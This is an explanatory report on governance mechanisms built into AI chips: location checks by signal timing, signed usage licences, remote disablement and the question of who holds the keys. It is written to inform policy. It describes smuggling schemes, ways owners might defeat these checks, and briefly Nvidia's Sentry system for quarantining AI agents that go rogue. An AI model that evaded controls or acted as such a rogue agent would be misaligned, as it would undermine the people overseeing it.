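# Who controls the governance mechanisms built into AI chips

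## AI chips, signing keys and the case for controls in hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that reports on or restricts how people use the chip. The idea has drawn attention mainly for the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of these processors, and a mechanism inside the chip could help enforce the restriction after the chip has left the country. It could also let countries check that others are keeping to an AI safety agreement. Both uses depend on secret cryptographic keys, and whoever holds those keys has some power over everyone who owns or rents the chips.

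### The chips and the firms that make them

A data-centre AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running a neural network. These chips were developed from the graphics processing units (GPUs) that draw images in video games, and engineers still call them GPUs. The usual standard for comparison is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Analysts convert other chips, including newer Nvidia Blackwell chips such as the B200, into "H100-equivalents".

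No single chip can train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Developers split the work across many chips, which exchange intermediate results over very fast links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100 chips as an example of frontier scale, and notes that the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade. Only a handful of organisations work at that scale.

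People who want rules for AI look to hardware because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds. High-end AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would leave almost all other chips unaffected. The argument weakens as developers learn to do more with less hardware. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear how close to the frontier such methods can get.

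A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, leads in chip design. TSMC in Taiwan made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and Samsung and Intel are the only other manufacturers near the leading edge. ASML in the Netherlands supplies the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A mechanism built into Nvidia's designs would therefore reach a large share of the world's AI computing within a few product generations, including in many countries that had no say in it. This concentration may not last, because China is spending heavily to make its own chips. Ansari warns that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty may not be ready before it ends.

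### Why export controls leak

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The concern, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), is that such chips would speed up a competitor's work on military and surveillance AI. But in January 2026 new licensing reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China (IST, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). A practical weakness throughout has been that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, knows very little about what happens to a chip once the buyer has it.

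Smugglers can deceive inspectors. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips through a reseller. The smuggler put the chips in a data centre in Malaysia for inspectors to see, then sent them on to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, complete with serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone to China.

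Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of all the computing power in the country and about as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000, though prosecutors have yet to prove most of them in court. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

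Renting chips is simpler, and it is legal. A Chinese company can use chips in another country over the internet without possessing them. Tan gives the examples of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that trained AI systems on around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent, which struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s. As of July 2026, the export rules did not directly cover cloud access, though a bill in Congress would let BIS regulate it.

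Discussions of chip controls often blur smuggling and renting, which require different remedies. A location check might expose the chips that left Malaysia, but it would not flag the rented chips in Indonesia, because they are at their declared location. Controlling remote customers' use requires rules for the cloud company, or some restriction on what the chip will do and for whom.

### Three functions

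Proposals for AI chips centre on three functions. With location verification, a chip answers timed messages from trusted servers at known places, and the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. With a usage licence, the chip runs at full capacity only while it has a valid signed message permitting a set period or amount of work. With remote disablement, someone other than the owner can stop the chip, either by sending a command or by withholding an authorisation the chip needs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design of the second kind, in which thousands of small circuits across the chip each check for current permission.

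In practice, licensing differs little from disablement. If the issuer declines to renew a licence, the chip stops or slows down just as it would on command.

### How a signature works

All of this depends on digital signatures. A signer makes signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with the linked public key.

A toy version of RSA, an older signature scheme, shows the arithmetic. Let the secret key be 7 and the public key be the pair (3, 33). Suppose the licence issuer wants to send the message "4", meaning that chip number 4 may run this month.

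- To sign, the issuer raises 4 to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384 = 33 × 496 + 16, the signature is 16.
- To check, the chip cubes the signature and again keeps the remainder. Since 16³ = 4,096 = 33 × 124 + 4, the answer is 4. It matches the message, so the chip accepts the licence.

If the owner of chip number 5 changes the message to "5" and reuses the signature, the chip rejects the licence, because the cube of 16 still leaves a remainder of 4, not 5. The owner needs the signature 14, which anyone with the secret key can compute at once. With numbers this small, the owner could also find 14 by trial and error, or work out the secret key from the fact that 33 is 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to do either at that size.

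The chip holds no secret in this exchange, so an owner who cuts the package open and reads the public key still cannot write a licence. The owner could get around this by replacing the issuer's public key with their own, so O'Gara and colleagues want the key stored in memory that nobody can modify. The check is also pure arithmetic, so it cannot distinguish a signature that the issuer gave freely from one that a thief made with a stolen key or a government obtained by threats.

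### Firmware, secure boot and attestation

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and manages its hardware, including its power, memory and links to other chips. The manufacturer can change it after the sale with an update. To stop anyone else from doing so, many chips use secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature at start-up and prevents the chip from starting if the check fails. The secret key that makes these signatures is called the firmware signing key. Whoever holds it can change the behaviour of every chip that checks against it, which the chip's buyer cannot do without it.

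Remote attestation uses the same arithmetic in the opposite direction. Each chip has its own secret key. An outside party sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs and returns that number with a measurement of the software it has loaded. The outside party checks the reply with the chip's public key and learns which chip answered and what it was running. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old reply. In this case the secret key is inside the chip, within reach of the owner's tools. An owner who managed to extract it could load it into a machine somewhere else and have that machine answer in the chip's place.

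These mechanisms are already in commercial use. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture and equips it with secure boot and attestation, mainly so that customers can trust a chip in someone else's cloud.

The chips' commercial security features protect a machine's user from outsiders and other customers, but a mechanism for enforcing export controls has to withstand attacks by the owner, who has physical access to the chip and can take as long as necessary. RAND, an American research institute, found in 2024 that the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (quoted in Ansari). This is the main technical reason to doubt that today's chips could enforce any restrictions against a determined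 state.

### The proposals of 2024

When BIS tightened the export rules in October 2023, it also asked for ideas for hardware features that could limit the training of large and potentially dangerous models. It suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some of the controls. Two 2024 publications shaped much of what followed.

The central proposal of CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) was to put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. If either was missing, it would stop the chip from working. CNAS estimated that leading firms could manage the necessary hardware security in 18 months at best and four years at worst. It suggested starting with firmware updates for chips exported to places with a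 high risk of smuggling, then moving to chips on which tampering leaves visible traces, and eventually to chips that resist tampering. Only a few governments would have to agree, because the supply chain runs mainly through the United States and partners such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

CNAS rejected secret monitoring and back doors, and wanted users to be able to prove facts about their work without handing over their data. It also noted that governments would not have to use the features as soon as they were in the chips. That makes the plan easier to adopt, but buyers would be accepting a power before anyone had decided how governments would use it.

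RAND's working paper, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, described particular mechanisms in more detail. Under "offline licensing", a chip would meter its own work and drop to 1% of its performance unless it received a new licence when the old one ran out. The paper compared this to Intel On Demand, which charges customers to unlock features already present in a processor. Under a second design, the "fixed set", a chip would be able to exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips, so that buyers could not combine small purchases into one large training cluster.

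Keys, secure boot and attestation already exist, but no licensing system combines them, and many chips already in service lack the firmware to add one later. CNAS could therefore fairly write that much of the required functionality was already on the market, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) can fairly describe these governance mechanisms as absent from current hardware. Location checking is closest to ordinary use, now that Nvidia is building its own version.

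### Who holds the keys

In its second paper, published in December 2024, CNAS used two older pieces of hardware as examples, Apple's Secure Enclave as a good mechanism and the Clipper chip as a bad one. The Secure Enclave is the security module in iPhones and MacBooks. The Clipper chip, designed by the US National Security Agency, had a built-in way for officials to reach users' private data. But how well the Secure Enclave protects users depends partly on what Apple chooses to do. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recounts that in 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help in getting into a suspected terrorist's phone. Apple fought the demand, the FBI hired someone else to break in, and no court decided whether the government could have compelled the company.

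The stakes are larger for AI chips, and many of the people affected live abroad. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political rather than technical, because many states will not accept a single point of leverage over their computing. CNAS wrote in its first report that a chip's licence key would come "from the manufacturer (or a regulator)", and much of the dispute is about who, other than the manufacturer, should issue that key.

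If a smuggler cannot remove a mechanism, neither can a lawful owner, even one whose licence a foreign government has let lapse during a trade dispute. Better engineering does not solve this problem. Some researchers think the solution is open designs and keys that several parties must use together. The case for these mechanisms depends on whether any such arrangement can enforce an agreed rule without also giving someone the means to coerce the people who depend on the chips.

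## How a chip's location is verified

Location verification is the simplest of the three functions to build, because it needs only a chip that can sign messages and a reliable clock somewhere else. The clock belongs to a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. Most proposals build on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The basic exchange is remote attestation with a timer added:

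1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server notes when the signature arrives and checks it with that chip's public key.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance, which gives a circle on the map with the server at its centre. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles.

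An owner can't fake the chip's location by changing its clock, because only the server's clock is used for timing. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone, so the ordinary processor in the same machine passes the messages along. This is safe as long as that processor cannot copy the chip's key or make signatures itself.

### From a delay to a distance

The message has to travel out and back, so the formula divides by two:

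maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in optical fibre. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply after 10 milliseconds.

- At the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away.
- At the speed of light in fibre, it is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

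Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so even in a vacuum a signal would need 25 milliseconds to get there and back. If a chip returns a signal to Singapore in less time than that, it is not in Shanghai. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, which are both less than 1,000 km from Singapore.

IAPS worked through a similar case with real network measurements. A Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A message between data centres in the two cities takes 4.665 milliseconds one way. A signal in fibre can travel at most 933 km in that time, so the chip cannot be in China. North Korea is not quite ruled out, but IAPS thought a chip there was very unlikely to get such a fast connection. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the message would take 24.24 milliseconds one way, and the limit would be 4,848 km. The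 regulator could not rule out China and would have a reason to investigate.

The result depends on the assumed signal speed. If signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply from the chip in Tokyo could have come from up to 1,400 km from Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 km away, so the measurement no longer rules it out. IAPS expected honest owners to fail often under this stricter assumption, perhaps in more than half of cases. Assuming the slower speed of light in fibre would let many more of them pass, but only works if the owner has no radio or laser link, which could carry a signal faster than fibre does.

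### What an owner can and cannot fake

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Delay is therefore a poor measure of a chip's distance, but it gives a valid upper limit, because congestion and detours can only add time. Landmarks repeat the measurement, typically about 20 times, and keep the fastest result.

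For the same reason, an owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer than physics allows. If a smuggler leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai, the computer receives the random number almost at once but cannot sign it. It has to forward the number to Shanghai and wait for the signature, which adds at least 25 milliseconds to the response time the landmark measures.

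All of this fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's key and copies it into the computer in Singapore. Today's chips are weak against physical attack, so *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. The server sends a random seed, the chip runs a program whose result depends on the seed and those differences, and the server compares the result with samples recorded before the sale. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, the method matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip, and 100% when it used the better of two runs.

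That result is promising for verifying a chip's identity, but the method cannot yet verify its location. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract before it can calculate a distance. An unexplained variation of a third of one percent in that time, or about 10 milliseconds, would change the calculated distance by about 1,000 km in fibre. Tee and Happel also say the method needs testing on many more chips and against people who try to speed up or simulate the program.

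The rule that a chip cannot look nearer has a second exception. Many schemes time messages between landmarks to measure how far a signal usually travels in a given time, and use that instead of the physical limit to draw their circles. These circles are smaller and more useful, but they assume ordinary internet delays, so a private link that avoids those delays could make a chip look closer than it is.

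Slow replies are harder to interpret. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as though it might be in a restricted country unless the measurements rule that out. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) treats a suspiciously wide area of possible locations as a warning sign. But a bad connection looks the same as deliberate delay. An undated, unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern over hours or days. Even then, slow replies seem to justify little more than a question to the owner.

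### Accuracy, landmarks and cost

Accuracy depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on rented chips using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. With 168 usable devices, they placed a B200 within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was. The round trip to the nearest device took 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip was at most 79 km from it. An older V100 had no landmark that close, and they could place it only within 270 km. In both cases they correctly rejected all 11 false locations they tried.

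An earlier test by the same researchers used far fewer landmarks and was less precise. The smallest circle around a machine in Sofia had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik. The B200 test began with 169 devices, but the researchers discarded one that reported an impossibly short delay, apparently because its registered location was wrong. These experiments timed the network path to the host machine and did not require a reply signed by a key in the chip. They are good evidence of how accurate the timing can be, but not of how well a full system would resist a cheating owner.

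Other estimates are in the same range. The unsigned plan cites academic work that achieved accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This accuracy is enough to tell most countries apart but not neighbouring data centres, and it may not be enough near a border. For example, the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, and one extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the radius of the circle of possible locations.

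The number of landmarks needed depends on what is being verified. IAPS thought several dozen would be enough to confirm that chips are outside restricted countries, with a few on each distant continent and roughly one per major city in places like East Asia. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide and the operator could rent them from cloud companies.

IAPS estimated that its small network would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The size of the network may explain part of the gap, since 500 servers at IAPS's tentative rates would cost $1 million to $3.25 million a year to run. At either estimate, cost is not a serious obstacle for a company of Nvidia's size or for a government.

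### Other ways to find a chip

A chip could instead report its own position from GPS, which can be accurate to about 3 metres. But satellite signals often do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who built a working GPS spoofer for about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. Newer satellite services authenticate their signals, and O'Gara and colleagues think these services could help near borders if owners install antennas.

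An owner can also sign a statement that the chips are where they should be. A false statement may help a prosecutor later, but it is still only the word of the person under suspicion, and a shell company can sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald compared several stronger checks that the United States could introduce within about a year:

| Method | Their rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | People can forge documents or hide behind other companies |
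| Visiting the data centre | High | Expensive and intrusive, and the owner may stage a display |
| Inspecting by live video | Medium | The owner may substitute AI-generated video |
| Recalling random chips | High | Requires a registry of owners and secure places to receive chips |
| Timing replies to landmarks | High | Works only when the chip is running and connected |

In a recall, an inspector picks serial numbers at random and gives each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a place such as a nearby US embassy. This leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. A recall is less disruptive than it sounds because data centres already swap out failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056.

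Delay checks can run continuously without a visit. But they give no information while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, and smugglers may well divert chips before anyone installs them. Physical inspections can miss undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspections of declared facilities in the 1980s, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using delay checks as a first filter, then sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspectors get much better evidence by having a powered-on chip sign a message than by reading a serial-number sticker.

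### Who runs the check

A location check is only as trustworthy as the people who run it. Someone who controls a landmark can report false times, which might hide a smuggled chip or cast suspicion on a lawful one. Researchers have designed schemes that still work when a minority of landmarks report false times, but these offer little protection if one organisation runs all the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald assign the landmarks to chip manufacturers, and Nvidia's version, part of a tool called Fleet Intelligence, uses servers that Nvidia runs. IAPS left open whether manufacturers or government agencies should be responsible.

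The landmarks also depend on whoever issues the chips' identities. In the unsigned plan, each chip gets a signed certificate at the factory, so the manufacturer decides which keys count as genuine. A registry would then link each certificate to an owner and an expected location. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run such a registry. A mistake in the registry could make an honest owner look like a smuggler even if every measurement was right.

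A third choice is who sees the results. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that a single result would show nothing about what the customer was doing with the chip. But anyone who combined many results with the registry would have a rough map of other countries' AI computing.

Some designs would reveal less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a proposed secure processor, called a flexHEG, that could contact the landmarks itself, perhaps without identifying the chip it belonged to. It would calculate its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. The recipient would have to trust the device to do the calculation correctly, so the device would need strong protection against tampering by its owner.

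Someone also has to decide what happens when a chip does not respond. The owner may have cut the power or blocked the messages to avoid the check. But the chip may also have broken, a firewall may be blocking unfamiliar traffic, or the data centre may keep its machines off the internet for security. The unsigned plan would require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, which would rule out some of the innocent explanations. It also discusses slowing or disabling chips after repeated failures, but only once thorough testing has shown that the system is accurate. If this were added, a lawful owner could lose the use of a chip because of a network fault.

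Reporting a chip's location does not disable it, so a chip in Shanghai that fails every check can go on training models at full speed. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips, would not by itself change that. A failed check gives whoever receives the report a reason to question the buyer and trace the reseller, and perhaps enough evidence to refuse the next order. BIS has few staff to do this, so a list of suspicious chips could save it a lot of time, though AI Frontiers doubts that it could act on the list without more people and money. IAPS compares an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is worth having because it catches the careless majority.

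The same information also gives its recipient some leverage over lawful owners. A manufacturer or government that doubted a customer's explanation for why a chip did not respond could refuse further sales to that customer, even if nobody could switch off the chips the customer already owned.

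## How a chip can be licensed, restricted or switched off

To disable a smuggled chip, a regulator needs a mechanism that acts on the chip itself. The most developed idea is offline licensing, in which the chip checks its usage licence without contacting anyone. O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into three parts: a licence that sets an allowance, a meter that counts how much of it the chip has used, and an action that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

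The researcher James Petrie has published two detailed designs. One, from April 2024, would add a licence check to the firmware of existing chips. The other, from September 2025, would build thousands of checks into the circuits of new chips.

### The 2024 design: one check in firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update. Each licence is a small signed file that has its own serial number, identifies one chip and grants it a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

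The check works as follows:

1. The chip starts through secure boot.
2. The firmware searches the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence.
3. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher serial number than any the chip has used before, and grants a sensible allowance (a negative number, for example, would fail). It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key.
4. If no licence passes, the chip shows an error message and does no computing until the owner supplies one.
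5. If a licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to its meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Clock cycles are a crude measure because they show how long a chip has been running but nothing about the work it has done. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to turn chips on or off. A regulator who wanted to restrict particular kinds of work could meter something else, such as arithmetic operations or data moved between chips.

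Much of the design is meant to stop owners from getting more use out of a licence than the regulator allowed. Naming the chip in the licence stops an owner from copying one licence to a thousand machines. A counter that can only go up stops the owner from going back to older firmware that has no licence check. Preventing reuse is harder, because the chip needs a record of past licences that the owner cannot erase. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn once and never restore, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them free. If each licence burned one fuse and 100 were free, six-day licences would last for about 19 months of continuous use. Licences that allowed more use would make the fuses last longer, but the chip could then run for longer after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Owners could also prepare for a cutoff by stockpiling licences, so Petrie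 suggests that regulators ask for a signed statement from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs to prevent others from changing it. The manufacturer could still release new firmware with a different public key or no licence check. The regulator therefore decides who gets a licence only as long as the holder of the firmware signing key keeps the regulator's key and the licence check in place.

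Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months, and thought that existing chips could have the check within a year, by the spring of 2025. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described chips that need a licence as a proposal.

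The main attraction of using firmware was speed, but the approach depends on owners installing the update. Governments could require installation by law or make it a condition of buying more chips. Neither measure would persuade a smuggler, who can leave the old firmware in place. The design also has little protection against physical attack. Petrie hoped that tampering would be too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

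### The 2025 design: thousands of checks in the circuit

In the firmware design, an attacker who defeats one check can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each one controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's work and independently allows or prevents it. A block might control some of the circuits that add numbers, or a junction that sends data left or right according to the first bit of its address.

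A block gets permission in four steps:

1. It generates a random number for one-time use, which engineers call a nonce.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authoriser, meaning whoever has the secret licensing key.
3. The authoriser signs the nonce and sends back the signature, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with the authoriser's public key. If it is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.

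The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on. It falls by one with each operation that the block lets through, and when it reaches zero again, the block stops the circuit it controls. If a block at a data junction has an allowance of a million, data stops moving through that junction after a million packets unless a new licence has arrived. A calculation that depends on the junction then fails, even if the rest of the chip still works.

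The nonce removes the need for a record of old licences. Each licence is a signature on a number generated by the block, so an old licence would work again only if the same number came up again. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, there would be about 36.5 trillion licences. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce would match one used in any of them is about 1 in 10²⁵. The nonce also prevents the simplest kind of stockpiling, because nobody can sign a number that the block has not yet generated.

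The factory builds the public keys into the chip's circuit as read-only memory, so no firmware update can replace them. The manufacturer therefore cannot substitute a different authoriser after the sale. Whoever approves the final chip design decides whose signature the chip will accept for the life of the chip.

The added circuits are estimated to take up little of the chip. A published circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates, and the paper rounds the total to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The paper treats this as roughly their share of the chip's area.

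Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that a small security circuit needs extra parts to hide its power use and detect interference, and these take up space. But blocks three times as large would still use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari's objection seems to matter more for the amount of design work than for whether the blocks would fit.

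### What an attacker would have to do

*Embedded Off-Switches* tries to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one to succeed. An owner with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and redraws microscopic wiring, might disable one block. To use the chip, the owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, then repeat the process for each additional chip. The features on advanced AI chips are also smaller than the most common of these machines can resolve. The design is mainly meant to resist a secret billion-dollar project to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal.

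Repetition protects against attacks that work on one block at a time, but much less against a flaw that all the blocks share. If every block is a copy of the same circuit, a mistake in the signature check or a back door added at the design stage opens all of them. The paper therefore recommends mixing several types of block, auditing the final design, and taking apart a sample of finished chips to compare them with that design.

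One of the alternative blocks uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the authoriser has to supply the bits at those positions. After about 100 licences, enough for five years by the paper's estimate, the owner may have seen half of the secret. A new request would then contain about 25 unknown bits, and trying all 2²⁵ (roughly 34 million) combinations at one guess per second would take about a year. That looks like an overestimate, because the owner could ask for a new request after each wrong guess and wait for one with few unknown bits. The block may still be useful as a back-up to thousands of stronger ones.

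### Why the chip stops by default

Both of Petrie's designs are fail-closed, meaning the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. A fail-open chip, which runs until it is told to stop, would be more convenient for lawful owners, but it works only if the command reaches the chip. A smuggler can disconnect the machine from the internet and put it in a shielded room, and the authoriser may not know which country it is in. An "off" signal can't be relied on under those conditions, so in the 2025 design a chip that receives no signal stops just as it would if permission were refused.

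Forzani (2026), in the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, ran into the same difficulty with a fail-open switch, which leaves the chip running normally unless a message arrives. An outside monitor sends a 64-byte message that turns the chip off or slows it down. Checking the message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than a millionth of a second on a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second, but delivering it is harder. Forzani tried hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences that the chip would decode by running a language model. However, statistical tests could pick out the sentences, and the decoding program left a recognisable pattern of activity. An owner who can recognise the message can probably block it, and the chip will then carry on as before.

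A fail-closed chip avoids this problem, but lawful owners lose their computing when something goes wrong. A broken network link, a faulty block or a failed server at the authoriser would eventually have the same effect as a deliberate refusal. Power cuts are a particular problem for the 2025 design because they reset every allowance to zero. Under the 2024 design, a data centre could keep spare licences on its chips and restart without contacting the authoriser, but under the 2025 design every block would first need a new signature.

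To handle network failures, the paper proposes licences that last for days and a backup route for messages, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. It estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, apparently per chip. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is enough for several hundred blocks, while 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. An ordinary data centre could easily send either amount. The transfer is a bigger concern for operators who keep their machines off the internet for security, because they would regularly have to let random-looking data out of the building and trust that it contained nothing else.

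### What people have built so far

*Embedded Off-Switches* reports no prototype, and nobody appears to have built a chip containing the blocks or tried to break one. The paper's size figures come from adding up the sizes of circuits published by other researchers. Several recent projects have tested parts of the general idea.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the closest device in principle, built on a small programmable chip. A hardware gate sits between the main processor and an accelerator, a circuit that does the heavy arithmetic for AI. A separate board approves each job in advance and seals it with a key that the processor's software does not have. The gate checks the entire job before letting any part through and accepts each approval only once. In a test with a language model, the device ran all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated.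 The check added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

This is good evidence that hardware can make an accelerator depend on outside approval without slowing it much. But El-Hadedy assumes that a trusted party controls the gate's key and its reset, and excludes physical attacks. A smuggler who had the chip would control the reset and have plenty of time to attack the circuit.

Forzani wrote the fail-open switch in the code that engineers use to specify circuits, and tested it on two small GPU designs. In these tests, the switch accepted genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. Unlike Petrie's main block, the switch stores a secret key on the chip, so an owner who extracted the key could forge commands.

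A chip could also slow down by degrees. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated this on a model of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Cutting the chip's shared cache, a small fast memory, to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% when a language model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was writing the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly reduced performance during writing instead, with little effect on reading. An authoriser could combine the two to slow a suspicious user without shutting down everyone else on the machine. The simulation covered only the slowing, not who would trigger it. Ma and Forzani say hardware enforcement still consists largely of policy proposals.

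Nvidia's Sentry system, announced in September 2026, has been called a "kill switch", but it acts on AI agents and does not license the chip or stop its owner from using it. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, reports that Sentry can quarantine a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. It runs on a separate processor and limits what the agent may reach. Nvidia's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* rejects kill switches in the company's GPUs as single points of failure.

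### Region locks

A region lock stops a chip from working outside permitted places. The chip might calculate its own location and shut itself down, or a regulator might check the location and refuse to renew the licence.

Such a lock also has to be fail-closed. An owner can always delay the replies to a location check, so a lock that acted only on proof that the chip was in a banned country would be easy to escape. Ansari describes a version from IAPS that instead disables any chip whose location can't be verified. This would stop smugglers, but it would also disable the chips of lawful owners who have poor connections or live close to a border.

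The advantage over ordinary licensing is that the same rule can apply to everyone. Any chip in a permitted place runs, and no official has to judge the customer. Whoever can change the list of permitted places holds the power, since removing a country would stop every chip in it.

### Limits on connecting chips

Another approach leaves each chip working but limits how many can work together. This would affect the largest training projects and spare most other users.

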